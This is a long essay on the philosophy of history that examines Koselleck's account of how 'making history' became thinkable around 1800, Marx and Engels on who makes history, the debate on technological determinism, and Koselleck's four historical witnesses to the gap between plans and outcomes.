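# Can Politics Steer a Technological Society? Marx, Koselleck and the Idea of Making History

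## How history came to be seen as something people make

To believe that people can make history is to believe that they can decide together what their society will become and then bring that about. Modern politics depends on some version of this belief. A party that promises to end poverty, or a government with an energy strategy for 2050, assumes that people can control much of the future. Philosophers and historians have disputed this assumption since the nineteenth century. Political actions often have results that nobody wanted, and the difficulty seems greatest in societies that change mainly through technology, because technologies such as the steam engine were introduced without a parliamentary vote. With artificial intelligence, governments now face a practical form of the question of whether a political order can direct such a society at all.

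"Direct" covers at least three activities. Planning means choosing a future state and arranging the steps that lead to it. Steering means influencing a process and correcting its course as results come in, without setting its end state. Institutional design means deliberately creating rules, offices and procedures that shape later decisions.

Suppose a town centre is congested with cars. A council that plans draws a map of how the centre should look in twenty years, with a ring road and a pedestrian square, and works backwards to what the builders must do each year. A council that steers raises the parking charge a little, counts the cars for three months, and then adjusts the charge again, without needing a picture of the town in twenty years. A council engaged in institutional design may have no opinion about parking, but it founds a transport board, gives it a budget and the power to close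 streets, and lets voters replace the board's members every four years.

These activities require different knowledge. The planners have to know roughly what people will want and what they will drive in twenty years. The steerers need an honest count, a charge that drivers respond to, and enough time between adjustments. The founders of the board need to know how people behave under rules, including people who would like to take over the board. So even if nobody can plan a society, it may still be possible to steer one.

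In its full form, the belief that people can make history holds that they can plan it on the largest scale and carry out the plan. German writers call this supposed property of history *Machbarkeit* (makeability) or *Verfügbarkeit* (disposability, in the sense of being at people's disposal).

### From many histories to one

Reinhart Koselleck (1923–2006), a German historian who taught the theory of history at Bielefeld, argued that this belief is surprisingly recent. He worked in conceptual history (*Begriffsgeschichte*), which traces how the basic concepts of a period arose and changed, on the view that people can only plan, fear or demand what they can conceive of. The historian Hayden White called him the method's foremost practitioner in the *Foreword* to a collection of Koselleck's essays. According to the *Introduction for Sediments of Time*, another collection, Koselleck's first two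 books dealt with the *Sattelzeit* ("saddle period"), his name for the decades on either side of 1800, when he thought the modern political vocabulary took shape. He applied the method to the idea of making history in a 1977 essay, "On the Disposability of History".

Koselleck begins with John Chetwode Eustace, a clergyman who toured Italy in 1802 and regarded it as a victim of the French Revolution. In his reflections, published in 1813, Eustace wrote that empire had moved west from Rome to Britain and would move on again, back to the east or across the Atlantic. He was certain that Britain would fall, though he could not say who would profit, and he saw the rise and fall of power as fate. Koselleck supposes that if someone had asked Eustace whether people could make history, he might have pointed to the chaos the French had just made in Italy. Yet the poet Joseph von Eichendorff, a younger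 contemporary who also disliked revolution, could remark in passing that one man makes history and another writes it down. Koselleck holds that nobody could have phrased it that way before the French Revolution, or at any rate before Napoleon.

On his account, the word had changed. For more than two thousand years Europeans had told, investigated and written histories, always in the plural. The German noun *die Geschichte* was originally a plural form, meaning a collection of separate stories, each with a moral or legal lesson. A lexicon of 1748 still described history as a mirror of virtues and vices, in which readers learn from other people's experience what to do and what not to do. If someone had said before 1780 that he studied history, his listener would have asked whether he meant the history of the Empire, of France, of theological doctrine or of something else, because a history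 had to be about a particular thing that had changed.

From about 1780 German writers began to speak of "history in general", "history in and for itself" and "history pure and simple". Contemporaries found the usage fashionable. Lessing avoided it even in his essay on the education of the human race, where it would have fitted. Koselleck also recounts that Frederick the Great asked the scholar Biester at the Prussian court what he was doing. Biester answered that he worked mainly on *die Geschichte*, and the king stopped short and asked whether that was the same as *Historie*. The king knew the word *Geschichte* but was puzzled to hear it used without an "of".

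Koselleck gives the new concept three marks:

- It was a collective singular. One word now gathered up the sum of all individual histories, at a higher level of abstraction, so that people could think of everything that happens as parts of a single process.
- It fused events with the knowledge of them. *Historie*, the older word for the account and the science, merged into *Geschichte*, the word for what occurs. Koselleck compares the result to what philosophers call a transcendental category, a concept that sets the conditions both for having an experience and for knowing it.
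- It had no outside. Nobody needed to refer to God or nature any longer to explain what history was or where it was going. Schelling, the idealist philosopher, wrote in 1798 that man has history "not because he participates in it, but because he produces it".

The idea that people can make history follows from these marks mainly through the fusion of events and knowledge. If history exists as history only insofar as people recognise it, it depends on them far more closely than a fate that overtakes them from elsewhere. If there is also nothing outside history to shape it, only people can make it. People who think this way will feel that they can foresee and plan history, perhaps that they must. Koselleck takes foresight and planning to belong to human action in any age, but after 1780 it became possible to treat the future of the whole world as something to plan, as a farmer plans a harvest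 or a general a campaign.

The year 1780 is best taken as a date for German usage, with the timing elsewhere left open, because Koselleck confined the essay to German sources. His related thesis that the plural "progresses" gave way in the eighteenth century to a single "progress" has been disputed. Rohbeck (2019) observes that this claim has become a commonplace and that Koselleck relied above all on German-language authors, has considerable doubts about it, and sets out to prove the opposite. The objection concerns progress, so the evidence about *Geschichte* has to be judged separately. It is still a slight problem for Koselleck's account of *Geschichte*, because he thought the two concepts largely coincided in these decades.

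### A future with room in it

A grammatical change would have mattered little if people had still expected the world to end soon. Until about the middle of the seventeenth century, Koselleck argues, Christians in Europe expected the Last Judgment to end earthly time, and they left the final settling of injustice to it. Even so, from the sixteenth century on, statesmen regularly practised political prognosis, estimating what rival princes would probably do. They could infer this from earlier cases because they assumed that nothing fundamentally new would happen before the end. A statesman could win or lose against his rivals, but he had no reason to think he could bring about a kind of society that had never existed.

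In the eighteenth century, advances in science and technology persuaded educated Europeans that there was no visible limit to what was possible. Kant wrote in 1784 that reason "knows no bounds for its designs". Experience lost some of its authority as a guide, because people cannot predict a future unlike the past from what has already happened. This also freed them to design that future. Technology thus helped give rise to the belief that people can make history, well before anyone named technology as the main reason to doubt it.

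### Kant's soothsayer

Kant's 1784 essay, *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, opens with human folly. People do not act by instinct like animals, he wrote, nor "according to a preconcerted plan" like rational citizens of the world (in the translation on the Online Library of Liberty). But he thought that what looks chaotic in individuals may show a regular movement in the species as a whole, so he looked for a plan of nature that people carry out without knowing it.

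Axel Honneth (2007), in *Pathologien der Vernunft* (Pathologies of Reason), distinguishes two arguments in Kant for assuming that history follows a plan. The first is for the observer. Because reason cannot accept a gap between nature, which is governed by causal laws, and moral freedom, which is not, the observer may read past events *as if* nature had pursued a purpose in them, the growth of the human capacity to set ends. The second is for the person who acts. Anyone who tries to do what morality requires must believe that it can be achieved. They must also assume that well-meaning people of earlier generations shared this belief, and they then cannot suppose that all the efforts of those generations came to nothing. In both arguments, no human being controls the plan.

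In Koselleck's reading, Kant went further and tried to turn nature's hidden plan into a conscious plan of rational people. Kant valued foresight above other mental capacities because all practice depends on it. He thought a forecast that merely expected more of the same would cripple the impulse to act, and he refused to call it a prognosis. He held that the future would be better because it ought to be, and he called the idea of a fate hanging over humanity a chimera.

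The sentence later writers quote most often comes from an essay Kant published in 1798. He asks how a history is possible a priori, that is, how anyone could know the course of events ahead of experience. He answers that it is possible "when the soothsayer himself makes and organizes the occurrences which he announces in advance". On its face, this endorses planning, since it suggests that anyone who wants to know the future should produce it.

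Koselleck warns that Kant wrote the line ironically, to provoke people he disliked. Honneth also reads the passage as mocking prophets, politicians and clergymen who predicted decline and whose own misdeeds did much to cause it. A ruler declares his subjects unruly, represses them for it, and cites the resulting unrest as proof of his insight. Since his forecast's success shows only that he had the power to make it come true, Kant's soothsayer is a fraud, or at best mistakes his own influence for knowledge.

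Kant's own answer in the essay supports the ironic reading. According to McCloughan (2003), in *Kant's Theory of Progress*, Kant looks for an event which indicates that the human race has the disposition and the capacity to be the author of its own advance. In *The Contest of Faculties*, the book that contains the essay, he picks the public response to the French Revolution in his own time. Spectators far from France openly sympathised with the republican side, with nothing to gain and at some risk to themselves. The risk was real, since the Prussian censor had stopped Kant from publishing the essay in a journal in 1797. McCloughan finds the inference weak, because the sympathy shows people pressing for progress that had yet to follow. Kant seems to have wanted a second support, for he adds that the mounting cost of war will force states to wage it more humanely, then more rarely, and at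 last to give up wars of aggression. Progress therefore depends on both conscience and self-interest. Kant wants governments in power to introduce reform gradually, and in his account no one directs the whole process.

Koselleck nevertheless credits Kant's question about a priori history with establishing the model of makeability, which is plausible as a claim about influence. He remarks that Kant's ideas at first had more effect in criticised and vulgarised form than his critical philosophy did. Readers could drop Kant's irony and reservations and keep his formula, in which prediction is certain because the predictor controls the outcome.

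### Weishaupt's reassurance

In Koselleck's view, Adam Weishaupt, the leader of the Illuminati, a secret society in Bavaria, crossed the threshold to seeing history as something people make. He wanted to undermine the state until it became superfluous. Good intentions had never been enough to justify such a future, let alone reach it. Weishaupt added the idea of a philosopher-historian, who would turn long-range forecasts into maxims for political action. He thought this was the most important of all professions, though it did not yet exist.

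Weishaupt starts with a political aim of his own, the disappearance of the state. He then describes that disappearance as something history will sooner or later accomplish anyway, and presents himself as someone who has understood this and is helping it along. This strengthens his will, because he now believes that he is carrying out a process far larger than himself and that success is assured. It also clears his conscience, because the outcome is no longer his doing. Koselleck calls this a reassurance, and he describes a history built in this way as a means of strengthening the will to hurry the planned future along.

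Someone who says "I intend to abolish the state" will be asked what gives him the right, and what happens if he has misjudged. He can avoid both questions by saying "the state is dying out, and I am easing its passage", although his actions and evidence are the same. The second wording also hides a difficulty. If the state will vanish whatever Weishaupt does, his conspiracy is unnecessary; if it will vanish only because people like him act, he is answerable for it after all. McCloughan lists a related complaint among the standard objections to theories of progress: if things are improving anyway, why should anyone try? The question is logically fair, but in practice Weishaupt drew the opposite conclusion and took the inevitability of the goal as a reason to exert himself.

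According to Koselleck, the reassurance conceals that any such design comes from one person's insight at one time and place and reaches no further than that insight does. Someone who believes in the design stops watching for the surprises that every history holds. Weishaupt soon met one, when the ruler of Bavaria suppressed the Illuminati. The text that Koselleck cites for the argument dates from 1788, when Weishaupt was living in exile in Gotha, so it is better evidence of the reasoning than of what motivated the society while it was active. Koselleck blames the failure partly on Weishaupt's theoretical naivety, though he adds drily that later events have shown that naivety does not prevent success.

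He also claims that people kept using this form of argument after its inventor's death. Liberals, democrats, socialists and communists added better social and economic diagnoses to it, and each of them could cite an objective history that was moving in the direction they already wanted.

### A slogan for people who wanted something new

The phrase "making history" did not come into general use at once. German speakers still associated *Geschichte* with Providence, and the phrase spread first among particular groups as the old society of legally fixed estates decayed. Koselleck describes its users as mostly activists who wanted to establish something new. The idea of a history that moved under its own power vindicated them personally and helped them win others over.

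Not everyone who spoke of making history needed the philosophical guarantee. The publisher Friedrich Perthes used the phrase hesitantly in 1822, when he said he wanted to publish for businessmen because they, not scholars, intervene in things and "so to say, make history". Soon afterwards he urged the middle class to claim a share of power. He argued that if every party took its turn at governing, all of them would grow fairer and wiser through the history they had made themselves, whereas people seldom learn such things from reading about history that others made. This overturned the old maxim that history is the teacher of life. In 1843 the democrat Wilhelm Schulz wrote that peoples would have little sense of their history until they made it themselves and ceased to be the dead material from which a few privileged classes made theirs. Heinrich von Gagern used the phrase in the Frankfurt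 Parliament of 1848, the assembly that tried to unite Germany under a constitution, to describe the size of its task.

Perthes and Schulz use "making history" as an appeal to their readers to take part and to answer for the result. Weishaupt drew nearly the opposite conclusion from his forecast. Perthes and Schulz were nevertheless sure that progress was on their side. Marx and Engels, who spoke for a class that had not yet won anything, were both more cautious and more certain. Engels wrote in 1878 that mankind would gain full control over history only with its leap "from the realm of necessity into the realm of freedom".

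## Marx and Engels on who makes history

More than thirty years before Engels wrote of that leap, he and Marx ridiculed the idea that thinkers make history. They did so in *The German Ideology*, a manuscript they wrote between autumn 1845 and mid-1846. Neither lived to see it in print, and the full text came out only in 1932. They were attacking German philosophers who had learned from Hegel that ideas move history, and who hoped to free people by criticising false ideas. One of them, Bruno Bauer, had written that only "criticism and critics have made history". Marx and Engels replied that such authors had reduced the theatre of the world to the Leipzig book fair.

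Marx and Engels explained the power of ideas by the power of the people who hold them. A class that controls the means of material production generally also controls the means of producing ideas, so its ideas prevail. For instance, where king, aristocracy and bourgeoisie compete for power and share it, the separation of powers becomes the dominant doctrine and its supporters declare it an "eternal law". A division of labour within the ruling class hides this connection, because some members rule while others make a living by perfecting the class's illusions about itself. Each rising class also has to present its interest as everybody's, which gives its ideas a universal form.

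Marx and Engels then describe, in three steps, how a historian can make it seem that "spirit" rules the world. He first separates the ruling ideas from the rulers, reporting that honour and loyalty prevailed under the aristocracy, and freedom and equality under the bourgeoisie, without asking who held power or how people earned their living. Next he arranges these ideas so that each seems to grow out of the one before, as if a single "concept" were unfolding itself. He can do this because the social conditions that produced the ideas really do connect them. Finally, since a concept that unfolds itself sounds mystical, he looks for persons to embody it and finds the philosophers, who now appear as "the manufacturers of history", a council of guardians who have ruled all along. Marx and Engels add that any shopkeeper can tell what a man claims to be from what he is, while German historians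 believe whatever an epoch imagines about itself.

The phrase is therefore a joke about philosophers and the historians who flatter them. Koselleck, who uses Marx to argue against makeability, correctly cites it as a jibe at ideologues. Anyone who uses it against governments and planners is extending it. Marx and Engels slightly support this extension, since they attribute similar illusions to jurists and politicians, including "practical statesmen", and trace these illusions to the work such people do. A minister who credits his programme with a boom that began before he took office makes the mistake they describe. But a minister also has a budget and a police force, and his decisions change things whether or not they have the effects he wanted. The philosophers claimed credit for events they had hardly influenced, whereas critics of planning accuse planners of causing large effects they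 did not intend.

Marx and Engels supported changing society on purpose. They wrote that a communist's task was to attack existing conditions in practice, but they insisted that this takes more than a correct idea. They argued that people could not abolish slavery without the steam engine and the spinning jenny, and that where the material elements of a revolution are missing, it makes no practical difference if someone has expressed the idea of it a hundred times.

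### Given conditions

Marx and Engels held that successive generations, rather than philosophers, make history. Each generation inherits productive forces, capital and social relations, uses them, and passes them on altered. Marx and Engels wrote that "circumstances make men just as much as men make circumstances". They denied that this sequence has a purpose of its own. Saying that Columbus discovered America in order to bring on the French Revolution makes a later event the goal of an earlier one and treats history as a person with aims. Weishaupt had relied on this idea of history when he presented the end of the state as history's work.

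Marx gave the best-known version of the thought in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852). He wanted to explain how Louis Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew and the elected president of France, had succeeded in overthrowing the republic in December 1851. "Men make their own history, but they do not make it as they please", Marx wrote. They make it under circumstances "given and transmitted from the past". Marx thus rejects both the view that Providence or a world spirit makes history and the view that anyone with enough determination can make whatever history they like.

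For Marx, the given conditions include tradition as well as tools and property. Tradition weighs "like a nightmare on the brains of the living", and even revolutionaries imitate the past. Luther took the role of the Apostle Paul, the French after 1789 modelled themselves first on the Roman Republic and then on the Roman Empire, and Cromwell's followers spoke in the language of the Old Testament. Marx compares them to a beginner in a foreign language who keeps translating back into his own. He thinks the imitation was useful, because the bourgeoisie needed heroic illusions to get through a struggle with an unheroic result.

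The events of 1848 to 1851 show what Marx means when he says that people do not make history as they please. The opposition to King Louis Philippe wanted to widen the franchise among people of property. When fighting broke out in February 1848, the army hardly resisted, the king fled, and the opposition found itself with a republic that each party understood in its own way. The Paris workers proclaimed it a social republic, which Marx considered out of reach given the material and the level of education available. In June they rose against the new assembly. The victors killed more than three thousand insurgents and deported fifteen thousand without trial. Three years later the republicans themselves lost the republic to Louis Bonaparte. Marx rejects the excuse that Bonaparte took the nation by surprise, because it does not explain how a few adventurers could capture thirty-six million people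 without a fight.

Marx is especially scornful of the democrats, who had pinned their hopes on the second Sunday of May 1852, when Bonaparte's term was due to end. They awaited the date as believers await the Second Coming and had already handed out the posts in the future government. Weishaupt had drawn energy from his certainty about the future, but these democrats, on Marx's account, used theirs as a reason to do nothing. Marx expected workers' revolutions, by contrast, to criticise themselves constantly, break off, and start again on what they seemed to have finished. That is closer to steering than to planning, although Marx had a goal in mind and expected the movement to reach a point where it could no longer turn back.

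### A result that no one willed

Marx's sentence leaves open how people who each act on purpose can together bring about something none of them intended. Engels took up the question in a letter of 21 September 1890 to Joseph Bloch, a correspondent in Berlin who had asked whether the economy was the only cause in history. In *Engels to J. Bloch*, he wrote that historical events arise from the conflict of countless individual wills, which combine like forces in mechanics. Physicists add two forces by drawing them as the sides of a parallelogram, whose diagonal gives the direction and strength of the combined force.

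Suppose two groups are pulling a heavy sledge across ice, one east with a force of 3 and the other north with a force of 4. The combined pull is √(3² + 4²) = 5, in a direction about 53 degrees north of east. Neither group chose that direction, but both affect it. If the eastern group let go, the pull would be 4 due north. If the northern group instead doubles its force to 8, the direction shifts to about 69 degrees, but however hard that group pulls, the sledge will never go exactly north while anyone is still pulling east.

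Engels argued that what each person wants meets resistance from everybody else, and that the result is "something which no one willed". He added that each individual will still counts, because it contributes to the result and is to that extent part of it.

Engels's image of history as the sum of innumerable wills raises a difficulty for his own theory, because it is not obvious why such a sum should have any steady direction, let alone one that depends on the economy. Engels answers that people's wills have causes, which are "in the last instance" economic, and that the economic movement asserts itself through an endless number of accidents. As an illustration, if a thousand people each pull with a force of 1 in a random direction, most of the pulls cancel, and the remaining force is typically around 32, roughly the square root of a thousand, in an unpredictable direction. If each person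 also pulls east with a force of 0.1, say because they all need cheaper bread, these small pulls add up to 100 and the crowd moves roughly east, although an observer could hardly detect the tendency in any single member. On this interpretation, economic conditions supply the shared pull and the accidents largely cancel out.

The arithmetic works equally well if the shared pull comes from religion or national feeling, so it cannot establish that the economy is decisive. Engels asserts this without proving it, but he limits the claim. He says it would be pedantic to argue that economic necessity alone made Brandenburg, out of the many small states of northern Germany, a great power, and that anyone who tried to explain the sound shifts of High German by economic causes would make himself ridiculous. He also takes part of the blame for followers who overemphasized the economy, because he and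 Marx had stressed it against opponents who denied it and had not always found time to do justice to other factors.

A further weakness of the comparison with mechanical forces is that people can respond to one another. The two groups with the sledge could stop, talk, and agree to go north-east together, and then they would have willed the diagonal. Elections, treaties and trade unions exist partly to make such agreements possible. Engels's phrase "no one willed" therefore fits an uncoordinated market or revolution better than a negotiated law, though even a law has side effects that none of the negotiators wanted.

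### Engels's leap

Engels thought this state of affairs would end. He made his argument in *Anti-Dühring*, the 1878 polemic against the Berlin lecturer Eugen Dühring that contains the leap "to the kingdom of freedom". Production follows an organised scheme within each factory, he says, but there is anarchy between factories. Competition forces every manufacturer to improve his machines and expand his output faster than markets can grow, which causes a general crisis about every ten years. Engels counted five such cycles since 1825, with a sixth under way as he wrote in 1877. Goods pile up unsold while people go without, although nobody wants this and each manufacturer is doing what he must to survive.

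Engels compares social forces to natural ones, which work "blindly, forcibly, destructively" until people understand them. His example is electricity, which destroys as lightning but serves people in the telegraph. If society took over the means of production, he argues, it could replace anarchy in production with regulation "upon a definite plan". Classes would disappear, and the state, whose job was to hold one class down, would die out. The administration of things and the direction of production would replace it. Only then would people make their own history with full consciousness.

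Engels follows his claim about the leap with a more modest one. From that time, he writes, the causes people set in motion will have the results they intend "in the main and in a constantly growing measure", or "to an increasing degree" in the wording of Koselleck's essay. Engels expects intention and result to overlap more and more, which leaves room for failures. Koselleck replies that history would be at an end if plan and execution ever coincided seamlessly, but Engels did not promise that they would.

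The letter to Bloch does not contradict this, because it describes how people have made history so far. *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* (Shaw, 1979) quotes an 1895 letter to the economist Werner Sombart in which Engels made the same qualification, saying that great events had come about unconsciously "up to now". Shaw explains the qualification by the Marxist expectation that the workers' revolution would be an exception, partly because the theory itself would inform the workers.

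Whether the exception is plausible depends on why results escape people's intentions. Engels gives two reasons, the conflict of wills and ignorance of how society works. Abolishing classes would remove one large source of conflict, but people without class interests could still disagree about what to do. Some would prefer shorter working hours and others more goods, or a railway in a different valley. The telegraph is also a weak comparison for overcoming ignorance of how society works. An electric current behaves the same way whether or not the engineer has published a theory about it, while people who learn of a plan adjust to it, and some will try to profit from it.

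### Did the critics become planners?

Marx had a defence, since he declined to design the future. When a positivist journal in Paris complained that *Capital* confined itself to a critical analysis of facts, he replied sarcastically in the *Afterword to the Second German Edition* (1873) that he had not been writing recipes "for the cook-shops of the future". He had already argued in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), his attack on the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, that theorists "improvise systems" only while the working class is too undeveloped to act for itself. Once the struggle takes shape, they need only observe what is happening in front of them and become its mouthpiece. On this view, a socialist theorist differs from Bauer's critic because the workers make the history and he describes it.

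The word "mouthpiece" also prompts the charge. Someone who speaks for a movement that is going to win anyway has the comfort Weishaupt had, of pursuing his own aim in the name of history. The same afterword strengthens the suspicion. Marx quotes at length a Russian reviewer who says Marx had proved that the present order must pass over into another "whether men believe or do not believe it". Marx doesn't object, and he calls the account striking and generous. But he gave readers far more than Weishaupt did to check his forecast against, including a detailed theory of wages, machinery and crises.

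The idea of a planned economy is itself harder to defend. Marx declined to prescribe the details, but he and Engels still assumed that a workable plan existed. Engels says explicitly that society can run production on a definite plan. Without a description of how it would do so, nobody could test the claim, and Hayek and others later argued that no planning office could gather the knowledge it would need. The administration of things also poses a political problem. Engels writes as if decisions about production would become technical once classes had gone. But whoever administers the building of a railway decides which villages it will serve, and people in the other villages will want a say.

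Engels later pointed to a limit on such knowledge. Roso (2024), in *Engels after Marx*, discusses Engels's 1895 introduction to a new edition of Marx's *The Class Struggles in France*, where Engels admitted that in 1848 he and Marx had expected a repetition of the French Revolution of 1789 and had misjudged how far capitalism still had to develop. Roso finds a general reason for such mistakes in the text: economic analysis always rests on past developments and so lags behind the political situation in which people have to act. Engels meant this as a warning to revolutionaries, but it applies at least as strongly to a planning authority, which would have to act on the same late information every day.

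Marx and Engels never planned an economy, but they can fairly be criticised for scrutinising other people's confidence in making history much more strictly than their own. Defenders can reply that the theory includes a safeguard, since it holds that a revolution fails where the material conditions are missing. According to Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), the philosopher G. A. Cohen took the collapse of the Soviet Union as a dramatic confirmation of Marx's theory for this kind of reason. If he is right, the Bolsheviks made the same error that Marx had found in the Paris workers of 1848, who proclaimed a society that their conditions could not yet support.

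### The hand-mill and the steam-mill

Because the safeguard gives great weight to technology, many readers have classed Marx as a technological determinist. Their favourite evidence is his sentence, in the book against Proudhon, that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with launching the modern debate on determinism. The remark is less stark in context. Marx is objecting that Proudhon treats economic categories as eternal principles, and he says just before it that people produce their social relations as much as they produce cloth.

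It is also doubtful as history. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, points to work by the medieval historian Marc Bloch which suggests that feudal lords themselves chose the mill, trying to suppress hand-mills because they could collect dues more easily at central water-mills.

MacKenzie, a sociologist, separates two claims that a determinist has to make. The first is that machines make history, meaning technical change is the most important cause of social change. The second is that technical change is autonomous, meaning it has no social causes of its own. Someone who accepted only the first could still hold that politics shapes society indirectly, by influencing which machines people build.

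The strongest evidence for the first claim is Marx's 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He distinguishes the forces of production, the means and abilities with which people produce, from the relations of production, roughly who owns what and who works for whom. The relations correspond to the stage the forces have reached. When the forces outgrow them, the relations become "fetters", and an era of social revolution begins.

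Cohen gave this its most rigorous defence in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He starts from the "development thesis", that the productive forces tend to grow in power throughout history. He then explains economic structures by their function: a structure exists because, at the given level of the forces, it gives the most scope for using and developing them. Suppose a new kind of loom is profitable only with two hundred workers under one roof, while guild rules allow each master three apprentices. A factory with wage labour would make full use of the loom, so people who stand to gain from it have a reason to get round the guild rules, and eventually the rules give way. The cause precedes the effect, because the change is explained by the fact that factories *would* be more productive, which is already true before the rules give way.

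Shaw, who defends a similar reading, prefers the term productive-force determinism, because Marx counts human skill and knowledge among the forces. He argues that people change their institutions because they do not willingly give up productive gains. He also insists that determinism is not fatalism, since the workers make the revolution. In a footnote that Jacobin quotes, Cohen says that the future is inevitable because of what people, "being rational, are bound to do". That would explain why anyone should work for an outcome that is certain, since it is certain because people will work for it. But the argument still assumes that enough people will see their interest and act on it together, which the workers of 1848 and their opponents did with very unequal success.

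Levine and Wright are critics of Cohen's book, but in *Rationality and Class Struggle* they call it probably the most substantial defence of traditional historical materialism ever made. Sean Sayers complains in *Marxism and the Dialectical Method* that Cohen turns Marxism into a form of technological determinism and neglects the dialectical method.

MacKenzie bases his case on *Capital*, where Marx gives his longest account of machinery. In his account, impoverished spinners and weavers first start to work for a merchant, often at home and on the same kind of wheel or loom as before, but the merchant now owns the material and the product. Employers then gather workers in one place, where they can supervise them, and divide the work so finely that a wire passes through as many as ninety-two pairs of hands before it becomes a needle. Skilled workers can still resist, because production depends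 on their skill. Machines then take over the skill along with the tool, set the pace of work and weaken the workers' bargaining position. In this history the relations between owners and workers come first and shape the technology.

Shaw had anticipated part of this. He grants that modern industry came long after capitalist ownership, but argues that capitalist ownership was itself a response to the productive forces of its day. He cites Marx's example of Rome, which had propertyless labourers, accumulated wealth and extensive trade, but did not become capitalist because its productive forces were too weak. He adds that if forces and relations simply determined each other, the theory could not explain why a particular economic system arises when it does.

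Shaw and MacKenzie disagree less than they suggest, since Shaw is explaining why one economic system replaces another over centuries, and MacKenzie why employers adopted particular machines within one system. MacKenzie has the better evidence on whether technical change is autonomous, a claim Shaw himself only partly accepts. On Shaw's reading, a government can delay the adjustment of institutions to new productive forces but cannot prevent it for long. On MacKenzie's account, politics can intervene earlier, because if employers' need for control influenced which machines they installed, laws about ownership and working conditions could influence that choice too.

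## Koselleck's argument that plans and outcomes diverge

Engels expected results to match intentions more closely once society ran its own production. Koselleck thought no reorganisation of society could make them coincide. In the second half of *On the Disposability of History*, he argues that human foresight, plans and their execution "always diverge in the course of time". He regards this as a defining feature of history.

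Forecasts, plans and their execution can go wrong separately. Suppose an energy ministry forecasts that a valley will need 100 megawatts of power in ten years and plans a dam to supply it. The rock turns out to be worse than the surveyors thought, so the engineers build a dam for 80. By the time it opens, the valley's aluminium smelter has closed and demand has fallen to 50. The forecast was 50 megawatts too high, the dam's capacity is 20 megawatts below the plan, and the ministry has an unplanned surplus of 30.

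Koselleck starts from Engels's idea of a leap into the realm of freedom. If society gained that kind of control, he says, the difference between foresight, plan and execution would disappear, man would become "God on earth", and history would be over. Koselleck argues instead that plans and outcomes diverge. He grants that this is a structural claim, one about how history works in every period, and that people held it long before the eighteenth century. He credits the Enlightenment with a further claim, that history always takes place in the expectation that it is unfinished, and so has an open future. A medieval Christian could have agreed that human plans go astray, but he expected an end at which God would settle everything.

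Koselleck calls the divergence of plans and outcomes a lesson of all previous history. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees, although it normally falls on the person who says "always". He looks for proof anyway, in cases that seem to favour the other side. He picks Marx, Bismarck, Hitler and Franklin Roosevelt, whose part in making history hardly anyone would deny. If plans and outcomes diverged even for them, it is reasonable to expect the same for people with less power.

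### Four witnesses

Koselleck discusses Marx first, presumably because so many of Marx's followers believed that people could make history. He argues that Marx built both his analysis of capital and his criticism of ideology on the difference between what people do and what comes about in the long run. He thinks nobody has stated the limits of making history better than Marx, who wrote that people make their own history, but under circumstances they inherit. Marx still drew practical directions from this insight. He thought people could make politics, but not the social and economic conditions under which they conduct it.

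Koselleck then cautiously suggests that Marx owes much of his political influence to such sentences, because they allowed his followers to keep postponing utopia. He names August Bebel, who led the German Social Democrats before the First World War, then Lenin, Stalin, Tito and Mao. When a revolution does not bring the expected society, a Marxist can always say that the conditions were not ripe, as Cohen did when the Soviet Union collapsed. So Marx supports the claims that a gap exists and that belief in makeability can survive it, but not the claim that the gap is permanent, since he and Engels expected it to narrow.

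Koselleck next discusses Bismarck, the Prussian minister who united Germany without Austria in 1871. He thinks the new empire would not have come about as it did without Bismarck's diplomatic skill, and notes that even people who deny that great men make history blame Bismarck for the consequences. Bismarck always protested against the idea of making history. In 1869 he wrote to the Prussian envoy in Munich that anyone who interferes arbitrarily in the development of history harvests unripe fruit, and that putting the clocks forward does not make time pass any faster. Soon afterwards he told the North German parliament that nobody should expect him to make history. In old age he still held that people generally cannot make history, though they can learn from it how to lead a great nation in keeping with its development.

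Koselleck reads these remarks as tactical. The Bavarians feared that Prussia wanted to expand at their expense, and Bismarck meant his show of patience to calm them while he pursued unification. In parliament he wanted to hold off a constitutional change that he thought premature. Koselleck still believes that Bismarck, in denying that he made history, pointed to a real difference between political action and long-term tendencies that no politician controls. On this point he finds Bismarck astonishingly close to Marx.

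Bismarck's case fits poorly with Koselleck's claim that plans and outcomes always diverge. Within two years of Bismarck's letter to Munich, Bavaria had joined a German Empire under the Prussian king, which is roughly what he wanted. Koselleck can reply that Bismarck succeeded because he correctly judged what the time was ripe for. But then a politician who respects the limits of planning can sometimes get what he planned, at least for a while.

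Koselleck experienced the consequences of Hitler's plans himself. Hoffmann and Franzel write in *Translating Koselleck* that he grew up under the Nazis, became a German soldier, and remained in Soviet captivity in Central Asia until the autumn of 1946. Koselleck writes that Hitler and his followers revelled in the word "history", lamenting it as fate while also treating it as something they could make. Campaigning in the small state of Lippe shortly before he became chancellor in January 1933, Hitler said that it did not matter what percentage of Germans made history, as long as he and his people were the last to make it in Germany.

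Koselleck reads this as an ultimatum that Hitler set himself. The more he felt that he personally had to make history, the more he misjudged his opponents and the time he had left. He kept treaties and promises for shorter and shorter periods, while his goals moved further off, towards the eternity in whose name he claimed to act. The dates of his best-known agreements mostly fit this pattern. Hitler renounced the non-aggression pact with Poland after a little over five years and the naval agreement with Britain after just under four, and he broke the Munich Agreement after less than six months. The pact with Stalin is an exception, since he kept it for twenty-two months.

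Koselleck argues that Hitler treated historical time as if his own will were the only one in it. But for every history there are at least two others, and they contain factors that nobody can manipulate. Bismarck, who knew this, succeeded, while Hitler refused to believe it and failed. Koselleck says Hitler did make history, but not in the way he thought. This is the clearest of the four cases because the gap between plan and result was so large. Yet the comparison with Bismarck implies that the size of this gap depends on the planner's judgement. If so, better judgement should narrow it, and Engels had said something similar about better knowledge.

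On 11 April 1945, Roosevelt, Hitler's adversary, prepared a message to the American people. "The only limit to our realization of tomorrow will be our ...", he wrote. The work for tomorrow was a peace that would end the beginnings of all wars as well as the current war. He died the next day, before delivering the message.

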